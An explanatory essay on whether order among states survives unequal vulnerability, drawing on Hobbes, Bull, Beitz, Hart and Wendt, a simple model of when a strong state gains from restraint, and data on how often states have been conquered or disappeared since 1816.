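# International anarchy as evidence on whether order survives unequal vulnerability

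## Equal vulnerability in Hobbes and its absence among states

International anarchy is the absence of a government above states. The United Nations has 193 member states, and none answers to a world legislature or police force. The term does not imply disorder, since governments trade, sign treaties, exchange ambassadors and, in most years, leave most of their neighbours alone. They do this under unequal vulnerability, meaning that some could destroy or subdue others without facing a comparable danger.

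Thomas Hobbes, an English philosopher who lived through his country's civil war, argued that people cannot live tolerably without a government. He based this argument on equal vulnerability, the premise that any person can kill any other. States have never been equal in this way, which may be why they can manage without a common ruler. Or inequality may leave weak states at the mercy of strong ones, in which case the survival of weak states needs some other explanation. The history of states is the largest body of evidence on whether order survives unequal vulnerability, and it bears on any future in which artificial intelligence (AI) leaves some actors far stronger than everyone else.

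### Hobbes's argument from equality

In chapter 13 of *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes argues that people are roughly equal in their vulnerability to one another. One man may be plainly stronger than another, yet "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by stealth or by joining with others who face the same danger. Hobbes thought minds were even more equal, leaving aside science, which few people possess. Prudence comes from experience, and equal time gives everybody about the same amount of it. As proof, he jokes that the surest sign of an equal distribution is that every man is content with his share.

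Hobbes argues that men of equal ability have equal hope of getting what they want. Nobody is so outmatched that he has reason to give way, so when two men want a thing they cannot both have, they become enemies. In his example, when a man settles on good land, plants and builds, others will probably join forces to take his crop and his life or liberty, and the invaders then face the same danger from the next group.

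The result is mistrust, which Hobbes calls "diffidence". He thinks the most reasonable way for a person to be safe is to strike early, mastering as many others as he can by force or trickery until he sees no power large enough to endanger him. Even peaceable people must do this, because some men enjoy conquest and carry it further than their safety requires, and a person who only defended his modest holding would not last long among them. In *Political Theory and International Relations*, Beitz (1979) notes that Hobbes's earlier books relied more heavily on the assumption that people love glory. In *Leviathan*, uncertainty about a few glory-seekers is enough to make every prudent person wary.

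Hobbes calls the outcome war, and defines war as a known readiness to fight over a stretch of time, just as bad weather is an inclination to rain over many days and not one shower. While it lasts, there is no farming worth the effort, no shipping, building or learning, and life is "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short". People can see by reason that each should give up the right to take whatever he likes, provided that others do the same. But whoever goes first leaves himself open to attack. Only a common power strong enough to punish those who cheat gives each person the assurance that makes restraint sensible.

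In Hobbes's account, striking early stops once no remaining rival could do harm. Nobody reaches that point among equals, but a sufficiently strong actor could, and would then no longer feel the fear that drives everyone else.

### Kings in the posture of gladiators

Hobbes expected readers to doubt that people had ever lived in a condition of war, so he offered several kinds of evidence. Householders lock their doors, and even their chests, although there are laws and armed officers. Many peoples in America, he believed, had no government beyond the family. Countries that once lived in peace sink into a similar condition in civil war. Finally, he writes that sovereigns "in all times" stand in the "posture of gladiators", with their weapons pointed and their eyes fixed on one another. They keep forts, garrisons and guns on their frontiers and send spies across them. Sovereigns are his most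 useful example because they remain permanently and visibly in the condition of war, which individuals leave when they set up a government. The example also fits his definition of war, which does not require actual fighting.

Then he qualifies the example. Rulers in this posture uphold the industry of their subjects, so the misery that goes with individual liberty does not follow. The Australian scholar of international relations Hedley Bull gave the fullest reading of this remark in a lecture for the three-hundredth anniversary of Hobbes's death. In *Hobbes and the International Anarchy*, Bull (1981) argues that the sovereigns who create anarchy in their relations with one another also make social life possible within their own states. He tests the point by imagining that every state scrapped its army. Each would still keep enough force to police its own territory, those forces would begin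 to count in relations between states, and the old dangers would return. Few people would choose to live in a society without police to escape those dangers.

Beitz finds it far from obvious that, as Hobbes remarks, people suffer less misery under governments with hostile neighbours than under no government. He adds that even if Hobbes were right, this would show only that agreement among states is less urgent than agreement among persons. The doubt is fair for people who live where the armies meet, but Hobbes's comparison seems sound for most people in most years.

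The domestic analogy treats states as if they were individuals without a government. In Bull's definition, which Hidemi Suganami quotes in *Reflections on the domestic analogy* (1986), it is the argument that because individuals need a common power over them to live in peace, states do too, and that the institutions of domestic society should therefore exist on a world scale. Hans Morgenthau, a leading member of the realist school, which sees world politics mainly as a struggle for power, wrote in 1946 that applying domestic legal experience to international law was "the main stock in trade of modern international thought", a line that opens Suganami's *The domestic analogy debate* (2009). Grewal's *The Domestic Analogy Revisited* records that several people who study the dangers of thermonuclear competition have called for a global Leviathan.

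Hobbes himself never argued that states should set up a common sovereign over themselves. Critics have often called this inconsistent, but Bull suggests it may not be, because in Hobbes's account people unite largely to resist attack from outside, and mankind as a whole has no outside enemy. Beitz criticised a sceptical use of the analogy between states and individuals in the state of nature, which holds that states have no moral duties to one another because no common power assures any of them that the others will keep the rules.

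### Bull's two objections

Bull's criticism is that states are very unlike persons, in two respects that bear directly on Hobbes's premise.

States are less vulnerable than persons. Bull draws here on Spinoza, the Dutch philosopher and younger contemporary of Hobbes. Spinoza wrote in his *Political Treatise* that two commonwealths stand toward each other as two men do in the state of nature, except that a commonwealth can guard against being oppressed. A man cannot, because sleep overcomes him every day, illness of body or mind often does, and old age does in the end. A state can post sentries in shifts, so its defence does not depend on any one member staying awake, sane or alive.

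Bull also cites the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz, who argued in *On War* that war never consists of a single instantaneous blow. A country resists with its army, its territory and population, and its allies, and it cannot bring all of these into action at once. Fortresses, rivers and people inland come into play only as an invader reaches them. Allies often join only after the fighting has begun, and may do so to restore the balance. Each round therefore leaves time to reconsider before the next. Even the final result is seldom absolute, since the defeated state often regards it as a passing evil that later political combinations can repair. Bull contrasts a state, which may survive a catastrophe, with a person, whose death is final. Hobbes's whole system depends on that finality.

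Clausewitz allows an exception that Bull leaves out. A country's territory and population cannot all come into action at once unless the country is so small that the first act of the war engulfs it. For such a country, war can consist of a single blow. This weakens Bull's point where one would most want to rely on it, because the weakest states often also have the least strategic depth and can only hope that allies will arrive later.

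States are not equally vulnerable. Great powers have less to fear than small ones, and islands, at least in some periods, have had less to fear than continental countries. Between the world wars, Canada could think of itself as living in a "fireproof house", while Belgium and Holland were directly exposed to attack. States now differ enormously in power. The United States has about 340 million inhabitants, produces close to $30 trillion in goods and services a year and spends more than $900 billion a year on its armed forces. Tuvalu, a Pacific island member of the United Nations, has about ten thousand inhabitants, an output in the tens of millions of dollars and no army. It could not threaten the existence of the United States by any of what Hobbes called "secret machination". Bull asked whether nuclear weapons might make states equally vulnerable, but doubted it because their spread up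 to 1981 had not removed the inequalities.

He also calls inequality "a basic condition of the kind of order that has grown up" in the modern international system. He makes this claim in one sentence and does not explain how inequality supports order, but Hobbes's argument suggests an explanation if we remove its premise of equal ability. Without equal ability, states do not have equal hope of getting what they want. A microstate does not compete with a great power for the same prize, and the great power has no need to strike first at a neighbour that cannot hurt it, so two of Hobbes's causes of war are absent.

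However, the same change also removes a protection. Hobbes's invader faces the same danger he inflicts, but a great power that invades a microstate faces hardly any danger from its victim. The weak state is then safe only if the strong one gains at least as much from leaving it alone as from subduing it. This restraint condition can hold for many reasons (other powers might intervene, occupation might cost too much, trade might be more profitable), but inequality by itself provides none of them. Bull's sentence is best read as a claim about relations among the strong and the absence of hopeless contests, not as evidence that weak states are safe.

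### What the analogy would require

Beitz reached a similar view two years before Bull by asking what would have to be true for Hobbes's conclusion to apply to states. He lists at least four conditions and argues that the world meets none of them.

| Condition | Why Hobbes's conclusion depends on it | What Beitz finds among states |
|---|---|---|
| States are the only actors | No other body can mediate, share risks or soften rivalry | Alliances, regional organisations, multinational firms and networks of officials all influence governments |
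| States have roughly equal power | Nobody can dominate, and nobody can afford to behave well first | Vast disparities |
| Each state can run its internal affairs independently of the others' policies | Self-interest seldom calls for cooperation | Jobs, prices, growth and security depend partly on what other governments do |
| Without an enforcer, no state can expect others to keep the rules | Keeping a rule alone invites exploitation | High voluntary compliance in many fields, from the post to diplomacy |

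Three of these are matters of degree and change over time. Beitz wrote in the 1970s, when economic interdependence was a new topic of research. A breakdown in trade or international organisations could make the world more like the one Hobbes describes. Beitz also concedes that shared interests do not guarantee peace. Inequality of power looks much more durable, and Bull calls it "perennial".

Beitz observes that the second condition is stronger than Hobbes needed to rule out an empire. It would have been enough to assume that no actor can dominate *all* the rest, and this may well be true of states. Full equality also makes the first step toward a better order too risky for everyone. When power is unequal, some states can take that step without much danger to themselves, and Beitz concludes that they may have a duty to do so.

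This seems right as a moral argument, but it does little to predict how strong states will behave, because a strong state's margin of safety lets it either act generously or take what it wants at low risk. Beitz himself does not regard war as a thing of the past, and he places international relations on a "middle ground" between the state of nature and domestic society.

### Order, survival and autonomy

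Order here means a pattern of relations that protects a few basic goals: limits on violence, kept promises and stable possession. It can exist without justice. A valley where one family owns all the land and never has to use its guns is orderly. The state system is a test of the claim that inequality rules out order. A long record of very unequal states living side by side, most of them unconquered at any given time, would count heavily against it. That record would not show whether the order is fair, because a small state may keep its borders for a century while accepting poor terms on fishing, trade or military bases.

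Bull's two objections point to another limit on this evidence. States are both harder to kill than Hobbes's individuals and less equal, and either difference might explain why they get along without a government. If the explanation is that they are hard to kill, their experience gives little reason to expect order among unequal parties who can easily be killed. Small, exposed states help separate the two explanations, since they are weaker than their neighbours without being especially hard to destroy. They are the closest historical cases to Hobbes's vulnerable person, except that they cannot hit back, and their fate is more informative than that of middling powers with mountains and large populations.

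Survival also differs from autonomy. A state survives if it continues to exist as a separate unit, and it is autonomous if it decides its own policy. Spinoza saw how widely the two can differ. On his account, a commonwealth is independent so far as it can plan and provide against oppression. It is dependent so far as it fears another's power, is kept by that power from carrying out its own wishes, or needs the other's help to preserve itself. A state can be dependent in all three ways and still survive.

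Beitz adds that people can survive when their state does not. They often live through a change of borders, and a threat to a particular government may not threaten any lives. So an individual's right of self-preservation does not automatically extend to a territory or a regime, and anyone who defends these must appeal to other rights that people have.

Hobbes's theory has no obvious place for those other rights. Bull points out that if some new Alexander came close to ruling the world, and other governments could no longer protect anyone, a consistent Hobbesian would seem bound to submit. In Hobbes's later dialogue on the common law, a student asks why the people would be worse off under a foreign conqueror if their own king may take whatever he pleases from them. The philosopher tells him to remember the English under William the Conqueror, when a man who grumbled at the lowly offices his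 Norman masters gave him got no reply except "Thou art an Englishman." Bull thinks this is a good answer, but one that Hobbes could not have drawn from *Leviathan*, since the man was alive and had a ruler who kept the peace.

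## How order can hold without a government

Hobbes thought lasting order required a ruler strong enough to punish those who break their word. In *The Anarchical Society* (1977), Bull described another source of order, a society of states. In his terms, states form a system when they have to take one another into account. They form a society when they also recognise some common interests, accept certain rules as binding and take part in common institutions. By an institution he meant a settled practice, such as sending ambassadors, not an organisation such as the United Nations. He listed five: the balance of power, international law, diplomacy, war and the special role of the great powers.

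### Bull's five institutions

A balance of power exists when no state can dictate to all the others. Bull credited it with keeping the system from turning into a single empire and, in some regions, with keeping a dominant state from absorbing its neighbours. He thought the other four institutions depended on it, because a state that could dominate everyone would have no need to bargain or follow rules. But the balance protects the system as a whole, and other states may sacrifice a weak one to maintain it. Between 1772 and 1795, Russia, Prussia and Austria divided up all of Poland, partly so that none of the three would gain on the others. Bull accepted that the balance must look brutal to a state in that position.

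International law sets out who belongs to the society of states and what its members may expect of each other. Under it, Tuvalu has the same formal claim to its waters as the United States has to its own. Diplomacy lets governments exchange messages, strike bargains and avoid needless offence. Bull saw war as both a threat to order and a means of maintaining it, since without a police force only war could stop a state that had set out to conquer the rest. Governments therefore try to confine war by reserving it to states and limiting its occasions and methods.

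Bull defines a great power as a state that is in the front rank of military strength, has at least one peer, and is accepted by other states as having special rights and duties. He excluded Napoleon's France and Hitler's Germany because they had the military strength but other states did not accept that they had these rights and duties.

Bull thought inequality simplifies the system even when the great powers take no deliberate action. If states were as equal as Hobbes's men, it is hard to see how any dispute would end. In practice, the strong can usually settle a matter among themselves and disregard the demands of the weak. The members of the United Nations form 18,528 pairs that might quarrel, whereas five great powers would form ten. If those ten relationships are stable, most other quarrels stay local.

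Great powers also manage the system on purpose. They try to preserve the balance of power among themselves, control crises and limit any war that breaks out between them. They use their superior strength over other states. Each may do so alone in its own region, or they may leave one another a free hand in their respective spheres of influence, or act jointly. A small state benefits when two great powers avoid a general war, but it benefits less from their spheres of influence.

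Bull acknowledged that this arrangement was unfair. He thought the great powers could keep their position only if other states tolerated it, so they had to avoid proclaiming it too openly or causing conspicuous disorder, and they had to meet some demands for change.

Bull's argument that inequality simplifies international politics seems stronger than his argument that great powers manage it. Inequality often settles who gives way, whatever the strong intend, but strength does not make a government careful with the international system. Bull soon had doubts himself, and in *The Great Irresponsibles?* (1980) he judged the United States and the Soviet Union poorly suited to the role of managers.

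### Enemies, rivals and friends

Bull linked order with shared rules and ideas. The American political scientist Alexander Wendt built on this but objected that governments can also share hostile ideas, such as the belief that war is glorious. In *Three cultures of anarchy*, Wendt (1999) argues that anarchy has no logic of its own. How states behave under anarchy depends largely on the role they expect one another to play, and he distinguishes three cultures by their dominant role. He names them after philosophers, but only as loose labels.

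| Culture | How states see one another | What they accept about violence | Prospect for a weak state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbesian | Enemies | No limits, since neither side grants the other a right to exist | Elimination, unless it finds a protector or nobody wants it |
| Lockean | Rivals | They may fight over interests but recognise each other's sovereignty | It may lose a war or some land but usually survives |
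| Kantian | Friends | They settle disputes without force and defend each other against outsiders | It survives and can expect help |

On this account, a weak state with the same army may be safe in one anarchy and doomed in another. Its safety also depends on why other states follow the culture's rules. Wendt gives three possible reasons: somebody forces them to, it serves their interests, or they regard the rules as legitimate. Any of these reasons can sustain any of the three cultures. The more deeply states have absorbed a culture, the harder it is to change. If a small state's neighbours respect its borders only because a third power would punish them, its safety ends when that power withdraws.

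Wendt points out that the United States could conquer the Bahamas and no one could stop it. He doubts that American leaders have weighed the costs and found them too high. He thinks it more likely that they accept the Bahamas' right to exist and so never consider conquest. This is plausible but hard to test, because a government that never considers conquest and one that has decided it would not be worth it both leave the islands alone. They would act differently only if the islands became much more valuable or much easier to hold.

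Wendt gives inequality little attention in this theory. He grants that the gap between great and small powers raises doubts about whether the system is an anarchy, but sets them aside. He therefore does not estimate how wide the gap could grow before the strongest stopped seeing the weakest as rivals.

### Hart on equality and sanctions

Within a state, force can make people follow rules they would not otherwise respect. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained why this works among persons and why it does not carry over to states in *Laws and Morals*, the ninth chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). He asks what rules any society must have if its members want to survive, and starts from a few obvious facts about human beings. One is that people can hurt each other. If they had shells that protected them from attack, as some animals do, the most obvious reason for a rule against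 killing would disappear.

Another of these facts is what Hart calls approximate equality. It resembles Hobbes's premise, but Hart is concerned with domination more than killing. Nobody could subdue the rest alone for long because, as Spinoza also saw, even the strongest has to sleep. Everyone therefore gains something from a system in which all hold back. Hart then imagines a few people who are immensely stronger than the others and need less rest. They "might have much to gain by aggression and little to gain from mutual forbearance". He adds that states already differ this much, so there is no need to picture giants.

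Equality also matters when somebody breaks the rules. In Hart's account, most people obey for reasons other than fear of punishment, and sanctions exist to reassure them that they will not lose out to those who cheat. But sanctions only work if the people who support the rules are stronger than those who break them. Among ten people of equal strength, nine can restrain one. If the tenth is as strong as twenty, the other nine would probably fail to punish him, and trying might do more damage than the original offence.

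Hart expected that the weak would instead submit to the strong "on the best terms they could make" and live under their "protection" (the quotation marks are his). Several strong men would each gather a following. These groups might sometimes fight, but the risk of defeat could keep an uneasy peace between them, and they might accept rules on matters they were unwilling to fight over. Hart thought the history of states illustrated this well enough. For centuries, he writes, organised sanctions had been impossible and law had kept to matters that did not touch "vital" issues. He wondered whether atomic weapons might restore the balance once they were available to all. Nine states have them today, so that condition is far from met.

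In his tenth chapter, on international law, Hart explains why states do not fight constantly even though nobody can reliably punish them. An invasion is public, whereas a thief may hope to go unnoticed. Other states may join the victim, and even a very strong state takes a serious risk by starting a war whose result it cannot predict. These natural deterrents allow long periods of peace, during which states find rules worth having. But because states are unequal, there is no guarantee that those defending the rules will be stronger than those tempted to break them. Organised sanctions could therefore be extremely dangerous and might add little to the existing deterrents.

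Legal scholars have argued mostly about another claim in Hart's chapter, that international law is a set of rules and not a developed legal system. In *The Concept of International Law in the Jurisprudence of H.L.A. Hart*, Payandeh (2010) replies that Hart should have asked whether international bodies perform the functions of a legislature, an executive and a court, not whether they resemble those of a state. Lefkowitz (2017) defends Hart in *What Makes a Social Order Primitive?*. On his reading, the main difference is that international society has no division of labour in making, applying and enforcing rules. In *International Law*, Waldron (2013) finds much of the chapter obtuse but credits Hart with insight on the absence of organised sanctions.

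Lefkowitz's reading is the most useful one for weak states. Without a division of labour, a wronged state has to do much of the enforcing itself. States have traditionally relied on this self-help, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of International Law*, although detailed rules now govern when a state may use force or impose sanctions on its own account. A great power can use self-help, but a microstate usually cannot. Lesser (2014), in *H.L.A. Hart on International Law*, observes that states can enforce the law against defeated, weak or unpopular countries but may be unable to enforce it against strong ones.

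International law can still be useful to weak states. Lesser cites Hart's point that many legal rules exist because people need some rule, and it matters little which one. The side on which ships pass each other is an example, and the width of territorial waters is partly one. A powerful navy does not want to collide with a fishing boat, so both follow the passing rule without enforcement. Territorial waters are a harder case because a strong state may want the fish in them. Equal legal status reliably protects a weak state where strong states also gain from the rule, but much less where they would gain from breaking it.

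### How far Bull and Hart disagree

Bull held that inequality helps produce order, while Hart held that it prevents organised sanctions. Both can be right, because sanctions are only one source of order. The strong men Hart describes, who protect their followers, avoid fighting each other and agree on lesser matters, resemble Bull's great powers with their spheres of influence.

Bull and Hart disagree about what the weak can expect. In Bull's account, great powers need other states to accept their position, so they have to offer something in return. In Hart's, the strong offer whatever terms they like, and the weak choose the least bad. It therefore matters whether the strong need anything from the weak, such as recognition, trade or military bases. Hart points to slave-owning societies, whose masters could be considerate towards one another while treating slaves as property. Such a society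 can last only if some of its members restrain themselves towards each other, but they need not show everyone the same restraint.

Both accounts also depend on more equality than they seem to. Bull's definition requires at least two great powers, and Hart's uneasy peace depends on each strong man's fear that another might defeat him. In both cases the strongest actors are roughly equal to one another, though the weak are not equal to them. Neither argument shows that order would be tolerable for the weak under a single actor with no equal.

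### When restraint pays

Hart's imaginary giants attack because they have little to gain from holding back. Whether a particular strong actor would gain more than that depends partly on how much it values the future. The best-known explanation of cooperation without a government is based on the same factor.

Suppose two traders deal with each other repeatedly. Each earns 3 per round if both are honest and 1 if both cheat. A trader who cheats an honest partner earns 5, and the partner gets nothing. If they meet only once, each earns more by cheating, whatever the other does. If they expect to go on meeting, an honest trader can refuse to cooperate again after being cheated. The cheat then gets 5 once and 1 per round from then on. If each trader values a gain in the next round at 0.9 of the same gain now, honesty is worth 30 in total and cheating only 14. The American political scientist Robert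 Axelrod made this reasoning famous in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984).

The argument depends on the victim being able to punish. A weak state sometimes can, for example by closing a mine or refusing to renew the lease on a naval base. But a conqueror can take the mine and the base, and the victim may then have no next round in which to retaliate. A description of relations between unequal actors therefore has to include what the strong one gets after it seizes the weak one.

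Let a strong actor gain *g* in every period in which it leaves a weaker one alone. If it seizes the weaker one, it takes *t* once and then gains *v* in every later period. It values each period at a fraction *d* of the one before. Leaving the weak actor alone is worth *g* + *dg* + *d*²*g* and so on, which adds up to *g*/(1−*d*). Seizure is worth *t* + *dv*/(1−*d*). The restraint condition is then:

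*g*/(1−*d*) ≥ *t* + *dv*/(1−*d*)

The numbers in the table are assumptions chosen to illustrate the condition, with *d* = 0.9 throughout.

| Situation | *g* | *t* | *v* | Leaving alone | Seizing | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 | 10 | 2 | 30 | 28 | Restraint |
| The territory is easier to exploit after seizure | 3 | 10 | 2.5 | 30 | 32.5 | Seizure |
| The same, but the weak actor offers better terms | 3.3 | 10 | 2.5 | 33 | 32.5 | Restraint |
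| The same, but an ally makes the attack more costly | 3 | 7 | 2.5 | 30 | 29.5 | Restraint |
| The same, but other states refuse to buy what the conqueror extracts | 3 | 10 | 2 | 30 | 28 | Restraint |

The weak actor cannot threaten the strong one's life in any of these rows. The weak actor is safe when something raises *g* or lowers *t* or *v*, and third parties can do much of this even if they are not certain to act. If the strong actor expects a one-in-three chance that an ally will inflict a loss of 9, the attack is worth 3 less to it on average, which is enough for restraint in the fourth row. But the ally must think the risk is worth taking, and a trading partner must accept the losses from a boycott. Hart's doubt about whether the defenders of the rules will be strong enough applies to these third parties too.

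The third row comes close to Hart's "best terms they could make". The weak actor survives because it gives up something in every period, perhaps fishing rights or a say in its foreign policy. Seizure may be unprofitable because the strong actor can get most of what it wants by threatening to seize, so the restraint condition can protect a weak actor's survival without protecting its autonomy.

The strong actor's patience does not always protect the weak one. It does in the starting case, where seizure replaces a steady 3 with a single 10 followed by a steady 2. At *d* = 0.8 the strong actor would prefer seizure, by 18 to 15. But suppose that conquest brings a loss at first and a profit later, so that *t* is −10 and *v* is 3.5. At *d* = 0.9 leaving the weak actor alone is worth 30 and seizing it only 21.5. At *d* = 0.98 seizure is worth 161.5 and leaving it alone 150. An actor that plans far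 enough ahead will accept an initial loss from war if it expects to do better in every later period.

The calculation leaves out much of what shapes a state's decisions. It treats the strong actor as a single mind, although a state's leaders may enjoy the glory of a conquest while its taxpayers fund the war and its soldiers fight it. A ruler who expects to lose office within two years may care little about what his country earns in ten years. Some leaders want a territory because they believe it is rightfully theirs. We could include that desire in *t* or *v*, but values chosen after seeing what a leader does can't explain why he did it. If Wendt is right about the Bahamas, some governments hold back without making this calculation at all.

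The strong actor may also miscalculate. If the true value of *v* is 2 but its leaders believe it is 2.5, they will invade even though restraint would have served them better. Even when the restraint condition is met, a weak state therefore depends on its stronger neighbour believing that restraint is the better choice.

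## How often weak states have survived and how often they have disappeared

Kenneth Waltz, an American realist, believed that strong states seldom eliminate weak ones. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), he compared states with firms and wrote that "the death rate among states is remarkably low". He asked which would still be around in a hundred years, countries that included the United States, the Soviet Union and Uganda, or companies that included Ford and IBM. He would bet on the countries, "perhaps even on Uganda".

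In 1979, the year the book came out, Tanzanian troops captured Uganda's capital and drove out its dictator, Idi Amin. Tanzania did not annex Uganda, which still exists. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, although many scholars regard Russia as the same state with less territory.

If Waltz was right, weak states have done well without a government above them. But Tanisha Fazal observed in *State Death in the International System* (2004) that scholars often assumed states seek survival above all and had never systematically studied how often they fail to survive.

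### Counting state deaths

Any count needs a rule for what qualifies as a state. The Correlates of War project, which supplies political scientists with their standard lists of wars and states, includes a country before 1920 only if it had at least half a million people and both Britain and France kept formal diplomatic missions there. Fazal thought this rule extremely Eurocentric. Her dataset, described in *State Membership in the International System*, keeps the population test but also accepts countries that had signed a treaty of alliance, commerce or navigation with Britain or France. She searched both countries' archives for these treaties. Her revision adds a number of states and gives many others an earlier starting date.

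A count also needs a rule for when a state has ended. Here, a state dies when it loses control over its foreign policy to another state, through conquest, annexation or similar means. Fazal also includes states that break up or merge voluntarily. Morocco died as a state when France made it a protectorate shortly before the First World War, although it still had a sultan. Some states come back, as Czechoslovakia did after Germany conquered it. Because the definition depends on formal control, a state that obeys its neighbour in every important matter still counts as alive if it signs its own treaties.

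Fazal reports in *State Death* (2007) that nearly half of the states on the map in 1816 no longer exist. Her full list runs to the year 2000 and contains just over two hundred states, including many that formed after 1816. About a third of them died, and roughly three-quarters of those deaths were violent, meaning that another state conquered or occupied the country.

Waltz's claim that states have a low death rate and Fazal's figures can both be true. If nearly half of the 1816 group disappeared, almost all of them before 1945, the average risk was about half a percent a year. At that rate, 199 out of 200 states would survive any one year, but a state would have nearly one chance in three of disappearing over 75 years.

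The risk fell sharply after 1945, when Fazal finds that violent state death "virtually ceases." The number of states rose from 64 in 1945 to nearly 200 in 2014. If states had kept dying at half a percent a year, more than forty would have disappeared over that period. Far fewer did, and most of those merged or broke up, as when East Germany joined West Germany in 1990. North Vietnam's conquest of South Vietnam in 1975 is a rare violent case. Fazal attributes much of the change to a US-backed rule against conquest, and she warns that violent deaths could become common again if American power or preferences shifted.

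The political scientist Douglas Lemke disputes part of this in *How States Die* (2025). He counts as a state any body that controls a populated territory, whether or not other governments recognise it, and calls the unrecognised ones "territorial contenders". His chapter "The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States" covers only the developing world. He finds that territorial contenders there became less likely to die after 1945, but recognised states did not. This is odd, since a norm against conquest among recognised states ought to protect them first.

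What Lemke counts may be part of the explanation. Kristian Skrede Gleditsch, a political scientist at the University of Essex, notes that Lemke's definition of state death is unconventional because it includes cases where a territorial contender replaces the government. The abstract of Lemke's book also treats Somalia's collapse in 1991 as a death, although no other state took Somalia over. Civil wars and collapses were common in poor countries after 1945, so counting them could hide a fall in conquest. His choice of region matters too, because leaving out the developed world excludes Germany's conquests in Europe and with them much of the violence that stopped in 1945. His result is a good reason to doubt that recognised states in poor countries became more stable, but it is weaker evidence about whether their neighbours went on conquering them.

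### The danger of lying between two rivals

Fazal also asked which states die. She used event history analysis, which estimates how a trait changes the risk of death in a given year among states that have survived until then. The method uses data from states that never died as well as those that did. She controlled for power, alliances and the change after 1945.

Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were significantly more likely to die than other states. Each rival fears that the other will take the buffer and gain strength and a better position. Neither can credibly promise to leave it alone, so a rival may seize a country it would have been content to leave independent.

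Under the restraint condition, even a slight suspicion that a rival will take the weak state can make its neighbour better off seizing it first. In the earlier starting case, leaving the weak state alone was worth 30 to its neighbour and seizing it 28. Suppose that in every later period there is a chance *p* that a rival takes the weak state, after which the neighbour gets nothing from it. The value of leaving it alone falls from *g*/(1−*d*) to *g*/(1−*d*(1−*p*)). With *g* = 3 and *d* = 0.9, a chance of one in a hundred per period lowers that value to about 27.5, so seizure becomes the better choice. At one in ten, the value is below 16. The weak state has done nothing to provoke this, and better relations with one neighbour might only alarm the other.

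Fazal found that some buffers survive because their neighbours have limited resources or a reason to hold back, but these cases are rare. Other scholars have since tested whether geography is the cause of buffers' deaths. Valeriano and Van Benthuysen (2012), in *When States Die*, examined territorial routes to state death as well as Fazal's. Lemke considered whether territorial disputes both turn states into buffers and kill them. In *Political Geography and the Survival of States* (2025), another chapter of his book, he finds no support for this but strong support for the danger of being a buffer, even with unrecognised states in the data. He also finds that buffers are more likely to lose wars, which helps explain why they die.

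Fazal found only a tenuous relationship between a state's power and its survival. Her buffer argument offers a partial explanation, since a moderately powerful state between two large rivals may be in more danger than a tiny state that no other country worries about an enemy taking.

German history shows how much a small state's location can matter. After the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, the Holy Roman Empire contained about three hundred territories that largely ran their own affairs. Wars and bargains in Napoleon's time removed most of them, and the German Confederation of 1815 had fewer than forty members. Most of these joined the German Empire in 1871. Liechtenstein, one of the smallest, stayed outside and is still independent. It borders only Austria and Switzerland, so Prussia did not need it to connect its own lands. Matthias Maass's *Small States in World Politics* (2017), which covers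 1648 to 2016, attributes the fate of small states more to the kind of state system they lived in than to their own conduct. The German case fits that view, because the princes of 1871 were no more careless than those of 1700, but their neighbour Prussia could now unite the country.

### The polities missing from the lists

Even Fazal's broader list requires a treaty with Britain or France, and it omits most of the peoples whom Europeans colonised. Griffiths and Butcher (2013), in *Introducing the International System(s) Dataset (ISD), 1816-2011*, argue that the Correlates of War list leaves out entire state systems and treats size inconsistently. Since 1920, the list has counted any member of the League of Nations or the United Nations, so it includes Tuvalu today but excludes a kingdom of 200,000 people in 1850. The list omits most small polities from the dangerous earlier period, which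 makes the past look safer for them than it was.

Their alternative, the International System(s) Dataset, requires that a polity governed its own population and that its sovereignty was either uncontested or acknowledged by the other actors that mattered to it, European or not. The first version also required a population of at least 100,000. *Codebook International System(s) Dataset (ISD), Version 2* (Butcher and Griffiths 2020) lowered this to 10,000. Subtracting the nearly 200 states that exist today from each total gives a rough idea of how many have disappeared.

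| List | Who counts before 1920 | States on the list | Share that disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fazal, 1816–2000 | At least 500,000 people and a mission from, or treaty with, Britain or France | Just over 200 | About a third |
| Griffiths and Butcher, 1816–2011 | At least 100,000 people and accepted self-rule | 363 | Nearly half |
| Butcher and Griffiths, 1816–2016 | At least 10,000 people and accepted self-rule | 482 | Close to three in five |

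The shares are not strictly comparable. The newer dataset can list one kingdom several times if it lost and regained its independence, and peaceful unions count as disappearances. But the share rises each time the list includes more small and distant polities.

The second version added 120 entries, all of which ended. Nine were small German states that ended on 18 August 1866, when they signed an alliance with Prussia. Another 56 ended between 1880 and 1914, mostly in Africa and Southeast Asia, as European empires expanded. The last to end was the Sultanate of Aussa, in what is now Ethiopia, in 1944.

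The polities added to the older lists had almost all failed by 1920, because those still independent then usually gained European recognition soon afterwards and were already listed. Their failure therefore doesn't show that no polity could survive without recognition. Judging the risk from the older lists alone would introduce survivorship bias, because those lists leave out these failures.

Survivorship bias can also hide the effect of weakness. In a hypothetical set of 100 strong and 100 weak polities, 10 of the strong and 60 of the weak disappear. A list compiled from European treaties includes all the strong polities and 35 of the 40 weak survivors, but only 5 of the 60 weak polities that disappeared, because most of those fell before a European government had signed a treaty with them. On this list, 10 per cent of the strong polities and 12.5 per cent of the weak ones disappeared, so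 weakness seems to make little difference to survival.

This kind of effect could partly explain Fazal's finding on power. However, Lemke's much wider count also shows no relationship between a state's strength and its death, so missing polities are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Differences among the weak may also have mattered little once the strongest were far enough ahead. In the 1890s, strong and weak West African kingdoms alike faced European armies with machine guns, and usually lost.

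### The kingdoms of Bali

The older lists miss states such as those on the Indonesian island of Bali. The Correlates of War list counts no states there in the nineteenth century, and therefore no state deaths. Bali appears on the list as part of Indonesia, which still exists and whose independence the Netherlands recognised in 1949.

Butcher and Griffiths added eight Balinese kingdoms. The codebook gives them eleven periods of independence, because Gianyar lost and regained its independence twice and Jembrana did so once. All eleven periods had ended by 1911. Some kingdoms lasted only a few years, while Klungkung lasted from before 1816 until 1911. The periods add up to about 470 years, which means one ending for every 43 years of independence, or a risk of a little over 2 percent a year. That is more than four times the risk for the states on Fazal's map of 1816. At the Balinese rate, a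 kingdom would have had about a five in six chance of disappearing within 75 years.

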